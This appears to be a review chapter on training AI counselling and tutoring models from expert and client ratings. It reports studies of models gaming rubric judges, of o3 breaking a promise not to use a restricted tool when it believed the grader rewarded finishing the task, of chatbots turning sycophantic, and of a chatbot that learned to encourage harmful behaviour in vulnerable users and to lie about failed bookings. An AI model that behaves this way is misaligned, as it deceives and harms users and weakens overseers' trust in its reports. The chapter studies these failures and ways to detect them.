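Training on expert ratings can teach a model to please the grader instead of the client. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, the judge's bias and random error, much as the earlier example split a client's rating into help, flattery and error. Gaming occurs when training raises the bias part without raising true quality. The judge might favour long answers, agreement, or a model's claims about its own work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues found models writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. A counselling model could similarly end each session with a reminder that it had set an agenda and agreed on homework.

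*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on criteria that gave about 90% of their marks for including particular statements, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The trained model's answers were longer and full of claims. A judge using the criteria preferred them on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and worse overall.

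Much of the CTRS also gives credit for including certain elements, such as an agenda, requests for feedback and homework. Higher scores require these elements to suit the patient, which makes it harder to raise a score just by adding them, but a judge may not apply that requirement strictly.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes detecting gaming by having a stronger judge from another model family score the model at intervals during training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's fall, the model may be gaming the training judge. A difference in generosity alone would keep the gap between their scores constant. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), developers can also make gaming harder by randomly leaving out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice.

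Huang and colleagues ran several checks on TherapyGym to see whether superficial changes to the therapist's replies would raise the judge's score. They took 320 sessions and rewrote two or three of the therapist's replies in each to insert CBT terms. The number of such terms rose from 1.87 to 6.38 per session, but the judge's average score fell slightly, from .232 to .228. Making the replies longer without adding jargon had a similar effect, with a score of .227. A few technical terms or length alone therefore do not raise the score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, during training, a model can find subtler ways to raise its score than a researcher would think of.

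Scores also improved when other AI models judged the sessions. The average on the nine rewarded skills rose by .40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge used in training, by .33 with o3-mini and by .48 with DeepSeek-R1. If the model had mainly learned to fit Claude's particular way of scoring, the gains with the other two judges should have been much smaller. With two patient simulators not used in training, the average on all 11 skills rose from .19 to .59 with one and from .16 to .62 with the other.

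But LLM judges can share a bias, as the four that Kiuchi and colleagues tested did, so the strongest evidence is a human clinician's ratings. The clinician, who had no part in developing TherapyGym, rated ten sessions from each version without knowing which was which, and gave averages of .19 and .69. The sample is small, with one clinician and 20 sessions, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

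Another result suggests that the judge may still be biased towards language models. Huang and colleagues used it to score 110 sessions by human clinicians that other people had labelled high quality. These sessions averaged .41 across all 11 skills, compared with .61 for the trained 4-billion-parameter model. The human sessions were motivational interviewing, so low marks for agenda and homework are to be expected. But the model also scored higher for understanding (.77 compared with .62), which good counsellors of any school should do well on. Simulated patients may be easier to understand than real ones, or the judge may give higher scores to the way language models write.

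### When a model acts on what it thinks will score well

These checks test whether the model learned the CTRS or just one judge's habits, but they can't show why it behaves as it does. A model could counsel well because training gave it good habits, or because it infers what graders reward and does that. Both models would get the same scores as long as the grader rewarded good counselling.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and papers. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that the developer wants the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. If the model follows the grader,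 the two copies will behave differently:

grader gap = how often the first copy shows the behaviour − how often the second copy does

Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may suspect a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also followed the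 grader's preferences more on coding style, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little.

The method seems to measure what it is meant to. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the user, the grader or the developer. On short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the one it had learned to please. Training that taught another model to cheat on tests raised its average grader gap from 33 points to 86.

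A reward-seeking AI counsellor might question Ruth's plan when it expected a CTRS judge to read the transcript, but praise the plan when it expected her own rating to count. It would still get excellent CTRS scores. Better judges would not expose the problem, because the counsellor would adapt to them too.

There is no evidence that TherapyGym's model does this. It is small and was trained for only 280 updates. The o3 results come from a much more capable model with far more training, and from programming tasks instead of counselling. The risk is more serious for a large model trained on expert ratings for a long time. A developer could test such a model using two copies. One would be taught that graders reward challenging a client's plans while clients' welfare calls for support, and the other would be taught the reverse. Both would then be given the same session with Ruth.

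## Training on recipients' ratings, and the pull toward sycophancy

Training a model on recipients' ratings usually raises those ratings. It also tends to make the model warmer and more agreeable, and in at least one large test with real users the model became less helpful. In the research on counselling, language models supplied the ratings, so the best evidence on whether such training encourages sycophancy comes from chatbot companies, which have trained on the reactions of real users.

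### A simulated patient fills in the questionnaires

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, trained a model in motivational interviewing using only questionnaires about the session. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who smoked or were obese, and who differed in age, earlier attempts to change and willingness to cooperate. Each time the counsellor was due to speak, the method went through the same steps:

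1. The counselling model wrote several possible replies.
2. The counsellor and patient models continued the conversation from each reply for five more messages.
3. GPT-3.5, working from a separate prompt, filled in a satisfaction questionnaire and a "working alliance" questionnaire for each version.
4. The replies with the highest and lowest scores became a training pair if they differed by at least 0.1, and the conversation went on from the best one.

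Continuing the conversation avoids a weakness of PSY-STEP, in which GPT-4o scored each reply before the client had responded. Baruch and colleagues also trained a version without this look-ahead. They repeated the training seven times for each and tested every version with all 96 patients.

| Version | Satisfaction | "Working alliance" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.52 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
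| Best without look-ahead (round 4) | 3.97 | 3.59 | 3.78 |
| Best with look-ahead (round 7) | 4.19 | 3.78 | 3.98 |

GPT-3.5 simulated the patients and produced the scores in both training and testing, so these gains don't show that other raters would prefer the trained model. Human assessments agreed only moderately with GPT-3.5's scores. The starting model, Llama-2-7B, had not previously been trained to follow instructions, which left it much room to improve. Without look-ahead, the average had fallen back to 3.57 by the seventh round.

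The alliance questionnaire also doesn't fully match Bordin's concept of alliance, because its 17 items cover warmth, understanding, closeness and ease of expression, but not goals or tasks. Therapists get credit for sharing feelings, not judging the patient and taking charge of the conversation. Taking charge is usually a fault in motivational interviewing, so a model could raise this score while getting worse at the method. A high score on the satisfaction questionnaire is harder to earn with charm alone, because its items cover whether the patient learned anything and whether it was relevant to everyday life.

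### Rewarding a better mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did without a questionnaire and rewarded a model for how the simulated user felt at the end. DeepSeek-V3 played users who each had a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply it wrote out the user's private thoughts and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, and the reward was:

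reward = final emotion score / 100

The training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on an emotional support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of two much larger models, GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4). The share of conversations in which the user's emotion score ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score hardly changed.

The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, again played by DeepSeek-V3. When Wang and colleagues tested the model on everyday small talk, which the training had not covered, its score rose from 37.8 before training to 62.1 after, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. Some of what the model learned therefore seems specific to the kind of conversation it trained on.

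Wang and colleagues also found that praise and deeper empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. They interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. As support, they report that advice lowered the user's emotion score early in training and raised it later, so the model may have learned when to offer it. But they had instructed the model to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them, and then rewarded it for the friend's mood. We would expect such training to produce more praise whether or not the praise helped. A model that cheered Ruth up by applauding her resignation would get the same reward as one that cheered her up just as much by helping her plan what to say to her manager.

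In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a tougher simulated user did worse, even when the test also used tough users (44.7 compared with 59.6 for the best type of model). The tougher user was more reserved and accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. The researchers think it gave too little encouragement early on for the model to discover what worked.

### How a sensible rating can reward flattery

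A rating can respond mainly to real benefit and still lead training towards flattery. Suppose a recipient's rating depends on how much a reply benefits them and how far it agrees with them, each from 0 to 10:

rating = 0.5 × benefit + 0.3 × agreement

| Reply | Benefit | Agreement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Flattering | 4 | 8 | 4.4 |

Training on these ratings favours the flattering reply, even though a point of benefit raises the rating more than a point of agreement does. A researcher who compared equally agreeable counsellors would therefore correctly find that the more helpful ones scored higher. Flattery did direct harm in the earlier example. Here the agreement itself is harmless, and the recipient loses out only because the flattering reply has replaced a more useful one.

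An extra point of agreement raises the rating as much as 0.6 points of benefit, so training will favour any change that loses less than 0.6 points of benefit for each point of agreement it gains. Moving from the candid reply to the flattering one loses only a third of a point of benefit per point of agreement. If agreement had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the candid reply would score 3.2 and the flattering one 2.8. The two replies tie when the weight is one-sixth.

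The arithmetic shows only that flattery can earn higher ratings than helping does. Whether it will depends on how much real people value agreement and how much benefit they give up for it. Often agreeing with a client doesn't conflict with helping them, because the client's plan is good. When the two do conflict, agreeing is usually easier, because clients say what they think during the conversation, but it may take months to find out what would have helped them.

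### An early experiment with users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users who value agreement very highly. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, stealing or becoming violent, and rated its reply. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, and another copy of the same model produced the ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then repeated the process with new conversations.

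The chatbot's advice was almost always sensible at first. When every user rewarded encouragement, it began encouraging harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The researchers then tried a more realistic mix of users, in which 98% preferred sound advice and 2% preferred encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice. It could recognise the 2% from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but it also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

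A developer who looked only at average ratings would probably miss this. If encouragement raised ratings by three points out of ten among the 2% of users the chatbot targeted, the average over all users would rise by 0.06. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, since this chatbot scored about the same on them as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but had side effects. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of their trips.

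The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. Each therapy conversation also had only one reply, so the user had no time to regret it. The experiment does show that a few such users can be enough to change how a model treats them.

### What chatbots learned from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. In its app, users can put a heart on a reply, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts. They added the reward model's score to the chatbot's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. They then randomly assigned users to these two versions or to one without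 the new reward.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | (baseline) | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. Training on users' reactions therefore made users happier, by this measure, but experts would probably have found the replies less useful.

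Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after a user said hello. Both new versions also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies. That would be a bad habit in a counsellor, but clients' ratings might encourage it too, since the highest-rated counsellors in Inaba's text sessions also asked fewer questions.

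Hearts had looked like a good signal before training. Users whose early conversations had more hearts were slightly more likely to still be using the chatbot in its second week. The reward model's average score also correlated .95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier models, none of which had been trained directly to get hearts. That accuracy did not prevent the problem, because the reward model had also learned that goodbyes attract hearts.

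A needless goodbye isn't sycophancy, although the replies also became more cheerful and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clearer case of sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that several changes, including the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

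Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It went ahead because of the users' reactions, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

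This is some evidence for listening to experts, but the testers were experienced model designers rather than clinicians, and several worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how sycophantic the thumbs ratings alone would have made the model.

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest why users' approval can be misleading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier looked for conversations in which Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, make value judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

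The ratings were lower than average when users had sent a message written by Claude, or taken a similar step, and showed signs of regret. But they were higher than average when users had adopted a false belief with Claude's support, and most of these users still held the belief. Users can give a lower rating only for harm they have noticed. Severe potential for distorting reality was rare, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations the researchers also studied.

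Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would encourage such behaviour. They used one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit problematic replies, and the reward model chose the best reply to each prompt. Its choices were about as likely as the average reply to take over the user's judgement. The reward model, which was built on broader preferences, therefore did not share the apparent bias of the raw thumbs ratings, but it did not reduce the behaviour either. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that training on preferences is not the main source of sycophancy in current models.

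### How people rate sycophantic advice

The thumbs ratings came from different people in different conversations, so users might have approved of the risky conversations for unrelated reasons. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, removed this problem by randomly assigning the advice people received in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would think them wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with an AI that took one of these approaches.

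| Effect of sycophantic advice | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62%, +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28%, −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the advice, in points on a seven-point scale | +0.64, +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants rated sycophantic advice 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return for more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had not.

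An advantage of 0.46 points is small compared with the differences between individual raters, but it would still matter in training, where a consistent preference for agreement adds up. The figure is also what remains after any points participants took off because they noticed the sycophantic advice was less useful.

The experiments compared endorsement with open disapproval, which is harsher than most counsellors would choose to be. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as mild endorsement. Ruth's counsellor questioned her plan while acknowledging how badly she wanted to leave, and people might rate that response as highly as praise. The experiments also measured what people intended to do about a conflict and did not check whether they did it.

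Two of the results limit what a developer can do about the problem. The advice affected people's judgement as strongly in a neutral style as in a warm one, so changing the model's tone is unlikely to help. Participants also often described the sycophantic AI as objective, fair or honest, so adding a question about honesty to a session measure might give a sycophantic model another high score.

### Lenient grades

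Universities had a version of this problem long before chatbots, because many consider student ratings when deciding promotion and pay. A lecturer could try to get better ratings by giving higher grades. Lecturers who give higher grades do tend to get higher ratings, but good teaching could cause both.

Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, studied a rule that capped the average grade in most courses at B+. The rule forced generous departments, mainly in the humanities and social sciences, to grade more strictly, but changed little in economics and the sciences, where grades were already lower. Students' ratings of their professors fell in the departments that had to change, relative to the others. This is good evidence that students reward lenient grading.

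The grade cap is weaker evidence that teachers grade leniently to get better ratings, because enrolment also fell in the affected departments. Attracting students was therefore another reason to grade generously before the cap. Grades in American universities have risen for decades, and student ratings are only one of several possible causes. Some lecturers probably refuse to lower their standards even when they would benefit from doing so.

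A model in training has professional standards only if the reward or earlier training supplies them. If accepting a weak answer or calling a muddled essay excellent raises the rating a student gives, training on that rating will reinforce that behavior.

### Warmth, sycophancy and collusion

Counsellors are supposed to be warm, so a developer who wants to prevent sycophancy has to decide which kinds of warmth count. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI. Most recognised it in open flattery and in replies that favour a user's position. They were divided over gentler behaviour towards the user as a person, such as a reassuring tone, softened feedback or avoiding criticism, all of which counsellors use, sometimes for good reasons.

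The definition of sycophancy affects which models look sycophantic. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models abandon correct facts under pressure, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of advice on personal matters.

The second benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), defines sycophancy as protecting a person's self-image too much. On general requests for advice, the 11 models tested validated the person's feelings 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people answering online. The models also avoided giving direct guidance in 84% of cases, compared with 21%. A supervisor might approve of both behaviours in a counsellor, since motivational interviewing relies on empathy and discourages unrequested advice. When the researchers described the same dispute from each side in turn, the models told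 both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases, which is harder to defend.

*When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026), an essay by a psychiatrist, applies the clinical idea of collusion to AI. Collusion means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, what other people report or what is known about the illness. Clinicians consider it an error even when the patient is being honest. A counsellor can avoid collusion and still be warm, for example by telling Ruth that being passed over again must hurt without also agreeing that her manager acted unfairly.

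Tahseen proposes three conditions under which an AI system can develop a similar fault:

- Nobody has assessed how reliable the person's account is.
- Training rewards agreement with that account.
- The system has no way to check the account against anything else.

Training on recipients' ratings easily meets the first and last conditions. Ruth both describes what happened at work and scores the session, and nobody asks her manager. The middle condition holds to the extent that people rate agreement more highly, and the experiments with advice suggest that they often do.

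Tahseen's essay is conceptual and has no new data. Tahseen acknowledges that an AI has no intentions and no therapeutic relationship in the human sense, so the comparison is only structural. The essay's most practical proposal is that clinicians should write rules for labellers of training data, explaining when a reply that challenges a distorted account is better than one that affirms it. Developers could then measure how well the labellers agree and whether the model's behaviour improves. However, an expert who reads only the transcript could also believe a plausible but unreliable account, so labellers might also need some of the client's history.

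### Would an alliance questionnaire resist flattery?

The main objection to all this evidence is that an alliance score also reflects agreement on goals and tasks, unlike a thumbs-up, a heart or a better mood. The objection has some force, but only for some of the alliance questions. The table gives a judgement of how flattery would probably affect answers to typical questions, since nobody has tested the questions individually.

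| What the recipient rates | Questionnaire | Probable effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist likes and appreciates them | WAI-SR, bond | Better score |
| The therapist cares about them even when disapproving of something they do | WAI-SR, bond | Unclear, because a flatterer never disapproves |
| They agree with the therapist on what to work on | WAI-SR, goals | Better score if the therapist adopts whatever the client wants that day |
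| They are clearer about how they might change | WAI-SR, tasks | Worse score |
| Therapy gives them new ways of looking at the problem | WAI-SR, tasks | Worse score, unless the praise comes with an appealing new story |
| They felt understood or supported | Session Reactions Scale | Better score |
| They felt uncomfortable | Session Reactions Scale | Better score, because flattery causes little discomfort |
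| They lacked direction | Session Reactions Scale | Worse score |
| The teacher doesn't let them give up when work gets hard | Tripod, Challenge | Worse score |

Items about tasks and challenge offer the most protection. The goal items offer less than Bordin's theory suggests, because a counsellor can reach agreement on goals by giving up the client's earlier ones. Suppose Ruth fills in the WAI-SR after a session in which the counsellor praises her plan, and after another in which he questions it:

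| Session | Goals | Tasks | Bond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Questions the plan | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The objection is right about the task items, but the average still favours praise. A developer who trained only on the task score would reinforce the questioning session. But that score records whether clients think the work is useful, and they can be wrong. The Harvard physics students thought they had learned less in the class that taught them more, and Cheng's participants thought sycophantic advice was better. A persuasive counsellor could convince Ruth that resigning is a new way of looking at her problem.

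Other evidence favours alliance questionnaires. CARE predicted higher alliance ratings when counsellors challenged clients and the clients responded well, so clients may not give lower ratings every time they are challenged. Clients also fill in the WAI-SR repeatedly over a course of therapy, so they can see some of the results of earlier advice before they give later ratings. If Ruth resigns after the counsellor praises her plan and regrets it by the next session, her rating may fall, much as Claude's users gave fewer thumbs-up when they regretted what they had done. The later rating helps only if training applies it to the earlier session and the client connects the bad result with the advice, which many of Claude's users who had adopted false beliefs never did.

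None of the systems described here trained a counselling model on real clients' alliance scores. Li and colleagues used CARE only to assess sessions between people, and Baruch and colleagues had a language model fill in their questionnaires. Developers could begin with a safer version of Williams and colleagues' experiment. They could reward one model with simulated clients' bond scores and another with their task scores, include a few clients who want encouragement for a harmful plan, and compare how often each model encourages them.

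## Using both kinds of rating together

Adding an expert's rating to a client's barely improves predictions of which clients will get better. The stronger reason to collect both is that clients and experts make different mistakes. Clients tend to overrate a counsellor who flatters them, and experts can overrate one who applies the expected techniques mechanically, so comparing the two ratings may help identify sessions that one alone would wrongly reward.

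### What a second rating adds

Suppose clients' alliance ratings correlate .25 with outcome and experts' competence ratings correlate .17, as in the meta-analyses of therapy. Suppose also that the two ratings correlate .30 with each other, which is an assumption (the study of anxious young people found .20). The best possible weighted sum of the two then has this correlation with outcome:

R = √((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

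Here a is the client's correlation with outcome, b is the expert's, and c is the correlation between the two ratings. The terms with c keep the formula from counting the same information twice. The result is:

R = √((.0625 + .0289 − .0255) / .91) = .27

Of every 100 clients whose combined score is above the median, about 59 would have better-than-median outcomes, compared with 58 using the client's rating alone. If competence correlates with outcome at only .03, the figure from studies that allowed for differences between therapists, the expert's rating adds almost nothing.

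The weights that best predict outcome give the client's rating about twice as much weight as the expert's. Equal weights predict outcome nearly as well (.26), but the choice of weights can make a big difference in training. The table uses the four versions of Ruth's session again. The first two columns of numbers are averages of the advantages from Ruth's marks and the supervisor's. In the last column, the reward is the supervisor's mark, except that any session Ruth marks below 4 out of 10 gets zero.

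| What the counsellor does | Equal weights | Ruth counts double | Supervisor's mark, with a floor for Ruth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | +0.14 | +0.46 | −0.28 |
| Praises the plan, then asks about her savings | +0.37 | +0.49 | +0.28 |
| Questions the plan | +0.63 | +0.30 | +1.39 |
| Tells her the plan is a mistake | −1.14 | −1.25 | −1.39 |

Training favours questioning the plan if the two ratings are weighted equally, but favours praise if they are given the weights that best predict outcome. The predictive weights are a poor guide for training because they come from sessions with human therapists, who seldom flatter clients much.

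Meta's experiment with hearts and OpenAI's GPT-4o update both used weighted sums, and in both cases the chatbot got worse. In a sum, a large gain on the score that is easier to raise can offset a loss on the other.

### Other ways to combine them

A floor removes most of the incentive to flatter, because the model gains nothing by raising Ruth's mark above 4. It also separates the blunt session from the one that only praises, although the supervisor marked both equally low. But if the floor were 6 out of 10, the questioning session would fail too, and training would favour praise followed by a question about savings.

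| Design | What it guards against | Remaining weakness | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Errors that the two raters don't share | A gain on one score can hide a loss on the other | Used in chatbots; the MET project tested a similar composite for prediction |
| Expert score as reward, client score as floor | Skilled-looking sessions that clients dislike | The model can still game the expert's score | Apparently untested with clients; AI tutors have used similar pass-or-fail checks |
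| Low client score triggers expert review | Problems that experts would not notice, and the cost of reviewing everything | Flattered clients raise no alarm | Tested with human therapists, mostly using symptom scores |
| Client's score compared with their own earlier ones | Differences between generous and strict clients | A poor first session makes later ones look good | Therapists do this; apparently untested as a reward |
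| Rating collected weeks later | Advice that feels good only at first | Many clients won't reply, and the cause may be unclear | Apparently untested for training AI counsellors |

The last two designs can improve the others. A mark of 4 may be normal from a strict client but a sign of a very bad session from a generous one, so a developer could set each client's floor slightly below their usual rating. If Ruth rates the session later, she has time to find out what resigning was like, but her rating still won't reflect mistakes she never notices.

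### What therapists do with a low score

Therapists who use the Session Rating Scale treat a low score as a reason to ask questions. *The Outcome Rating Scales (ORS) & Session Rating Scales (SRS)* (Low, Miller and Squire, 2012), a guide for British children's mental health services, sets the cutoff at 36 out of 40. If the total is lower, the therapist thanks the client for being honest and asks what to do differently next time. The therapist should also ask about a drop of even one point, and about any line below 9. Even when scores are high, the guide suggests asking whether anything could be better.

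Duncan and Reese (2015) explain in *The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS)* that most clients score above the cutoff of 36. A score at or below it is therefore unusual, but does not show that the client will do badly. They also describe an experiment in which clients gave similar scores whether they filled in the form in front of the therapist, in private or anonymously. This suggests that the therapist's presence does not inflate scores much, although a client who is fond of the therapist might be generous in private too.

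If Ruth's counsellor asked why she rated the session 5 out of 10, she could tell him that she had wanted to prepare for the conversation with her manager. He could then help her do that next time and keep asking the questions the supervisor admired. Training an AI counsellor on the score alone would make it less likely to repeat anything from the session, including those questions. The AI could instead ask what was missing and remember the answer for the next session, which requires no training.

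### Does the feedback help?

Researchers have tested giving therapists feedback from clients far more thoroughly than any way of combining ratings in AI training. In most feedback systems, clients regularly report their symptoms or how life is going, and the therapist sees the results. PCOMS combines a four-line scale for how the client's life is going with the Session Rating Scale, so trials of the whole system can't show how much the session rating contributes.

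de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients, some of them not randomised. Symptoms improved by 0.15 standard deviations more with feedback than without. If we picked one patient from each group at random, the one with feedback would have improved more about 54% of the time. The effect was 0.17 for patients who were not progressing as expected, and slightly fewer patients dropped out.

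Other meta-analyses also mostly report small effects. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven of them. Rognstad and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 across 39 studies, and Kendrick and colleagues found 0.07 across 12, which was not significantly different from zero. For PCOMS, one analysis of eight studies found 0.40, but another of 13 found 0.13.

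Duncan and Reese report larger effects for PCOMS, from 0.28 to 0.54 in individual trials. Duncan earns royalties from the system, and the trials measured improvement on the same scale that clients had been filling in for their therapists to see. The 2024 review warns that clients may then report progress partly because they know it is expected. It also notes that studies of patients with very severe disorders found no benefit and sometimes possible harm.

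Feedback seems to work better when warnings come with help in responding to them. For patients who were not progressing, the review reports effects of 0.35 to 0.49 when therapists also had tools for finding out why, such as extra questionnaires. A warning alone may only demoralise people. Center for Psychotherapy Research's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025) similarly concludes from 47 qualitative studies that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists work the scores into their sessions. In some trials, up to half of clinicians did not use the feedback in their decisions.

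Experts need the warning. In one study that the review describes, clinicians expected three of their 550 patients to get worse, and 40 did. Those clinicians had met their patients, whereas an expert reading an AI counsellor's transcripts has not. Weaker therapists may also gain the most from feedback. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* pools six trials with 131 therapists and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

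For an AI counsellor, using low client ratings as an alarm would also save money. If clients rated 10,000 sessions and experts reviewed only the 1,000 with the lowest ratings, the reviews would take 1,417 to 2,000 hours at the earlier rates and cost $71,000 to $100,000, a tenth of the cost of reviewing every session. But a session in which the client enjoyed being flattered will not be among the lowest 1,000, so experts should also review a random sample of the other sessions. Reviewing another 500 would bring the total cost to between $106,000 and $150,000.

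### Three ratings from one model

In *Ψ-ARENA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave AI counsellors feedback based on several kinds of rating. Eight language models each counselled 100 simulated clients for 25 rounds. GPT-4o played the clients and then filled in three forms, answering as the client, a supervisor and the counsellor. It also wrote advice on replies that had scored badly, which the counselling models used to rewrite those replies. The models' weights did not change, so this was not training, but the researchers suggest using the original and rewritten replies for training later.

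Rewriting raised the share of GLM-4-Plus sessions that passed from 39% to 94%, the largest improvement of any model. According to the paper, a session had to pass all three forms, but the figures contradict this. Before rewriting, 84% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sessions passed overall, but only 47% passed on the supervisor's form. The overall rate probably came from an average, so a good score on one form could make up for a failure on another.

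Most of the improvement was on the supervisor's and counsellor's forms. Zhu and colleagues think this shows that professional feedback does more than clients' feedback to improve counselling. But the models received all three kinds of feedback together. There was also more room to improve on the supervisor's form, which GLM-4-Plus had passed in only 14% of sessions, compared with 43% for the client's.

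The ratings can conflict. When the researchers told the models how to conduct a counselling session, the supervisor's score rose for all eight models, but the client's score fell slightly for three of them. GPT-4o can therefore give different ratings from different points of view, but any bias it has toward a certain style could still affect all three forms, and combining them would not remove it.

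Two psychology graduate students checked the scores by ranking 30 dialogues from four of the models. Their rankings largely matched GPT-4o's, most closely on the client's form. But they had not been the clients, so, like GPT-4o, they were guessing how a client would feel.

### Rewarding what students can do

Developers of AI tutors can also use what students do after a session. In the earlier work by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the student model could reread the tutor's answer before trying the problem again. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, removed that shortcut. Their student, also a language model, gets a new problem of the same kind and can see only its own side of the conversation. If its solve rate goes up, the reward is based on:

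gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

A rise in solve rate from 25% to 50% gives a gain of 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, because the student has made a third of the possible improvement. The researchers measure the first solve rate before the tutor says anything, so the tutor can't raise the gain by confusing the student at the start. A developer who compares clients' ratings with their own earlier ratings would need a similar precaution.

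An LLM judge also checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not give away the solution. A session that fails either check gets a fixed penalty, however much the student gained.

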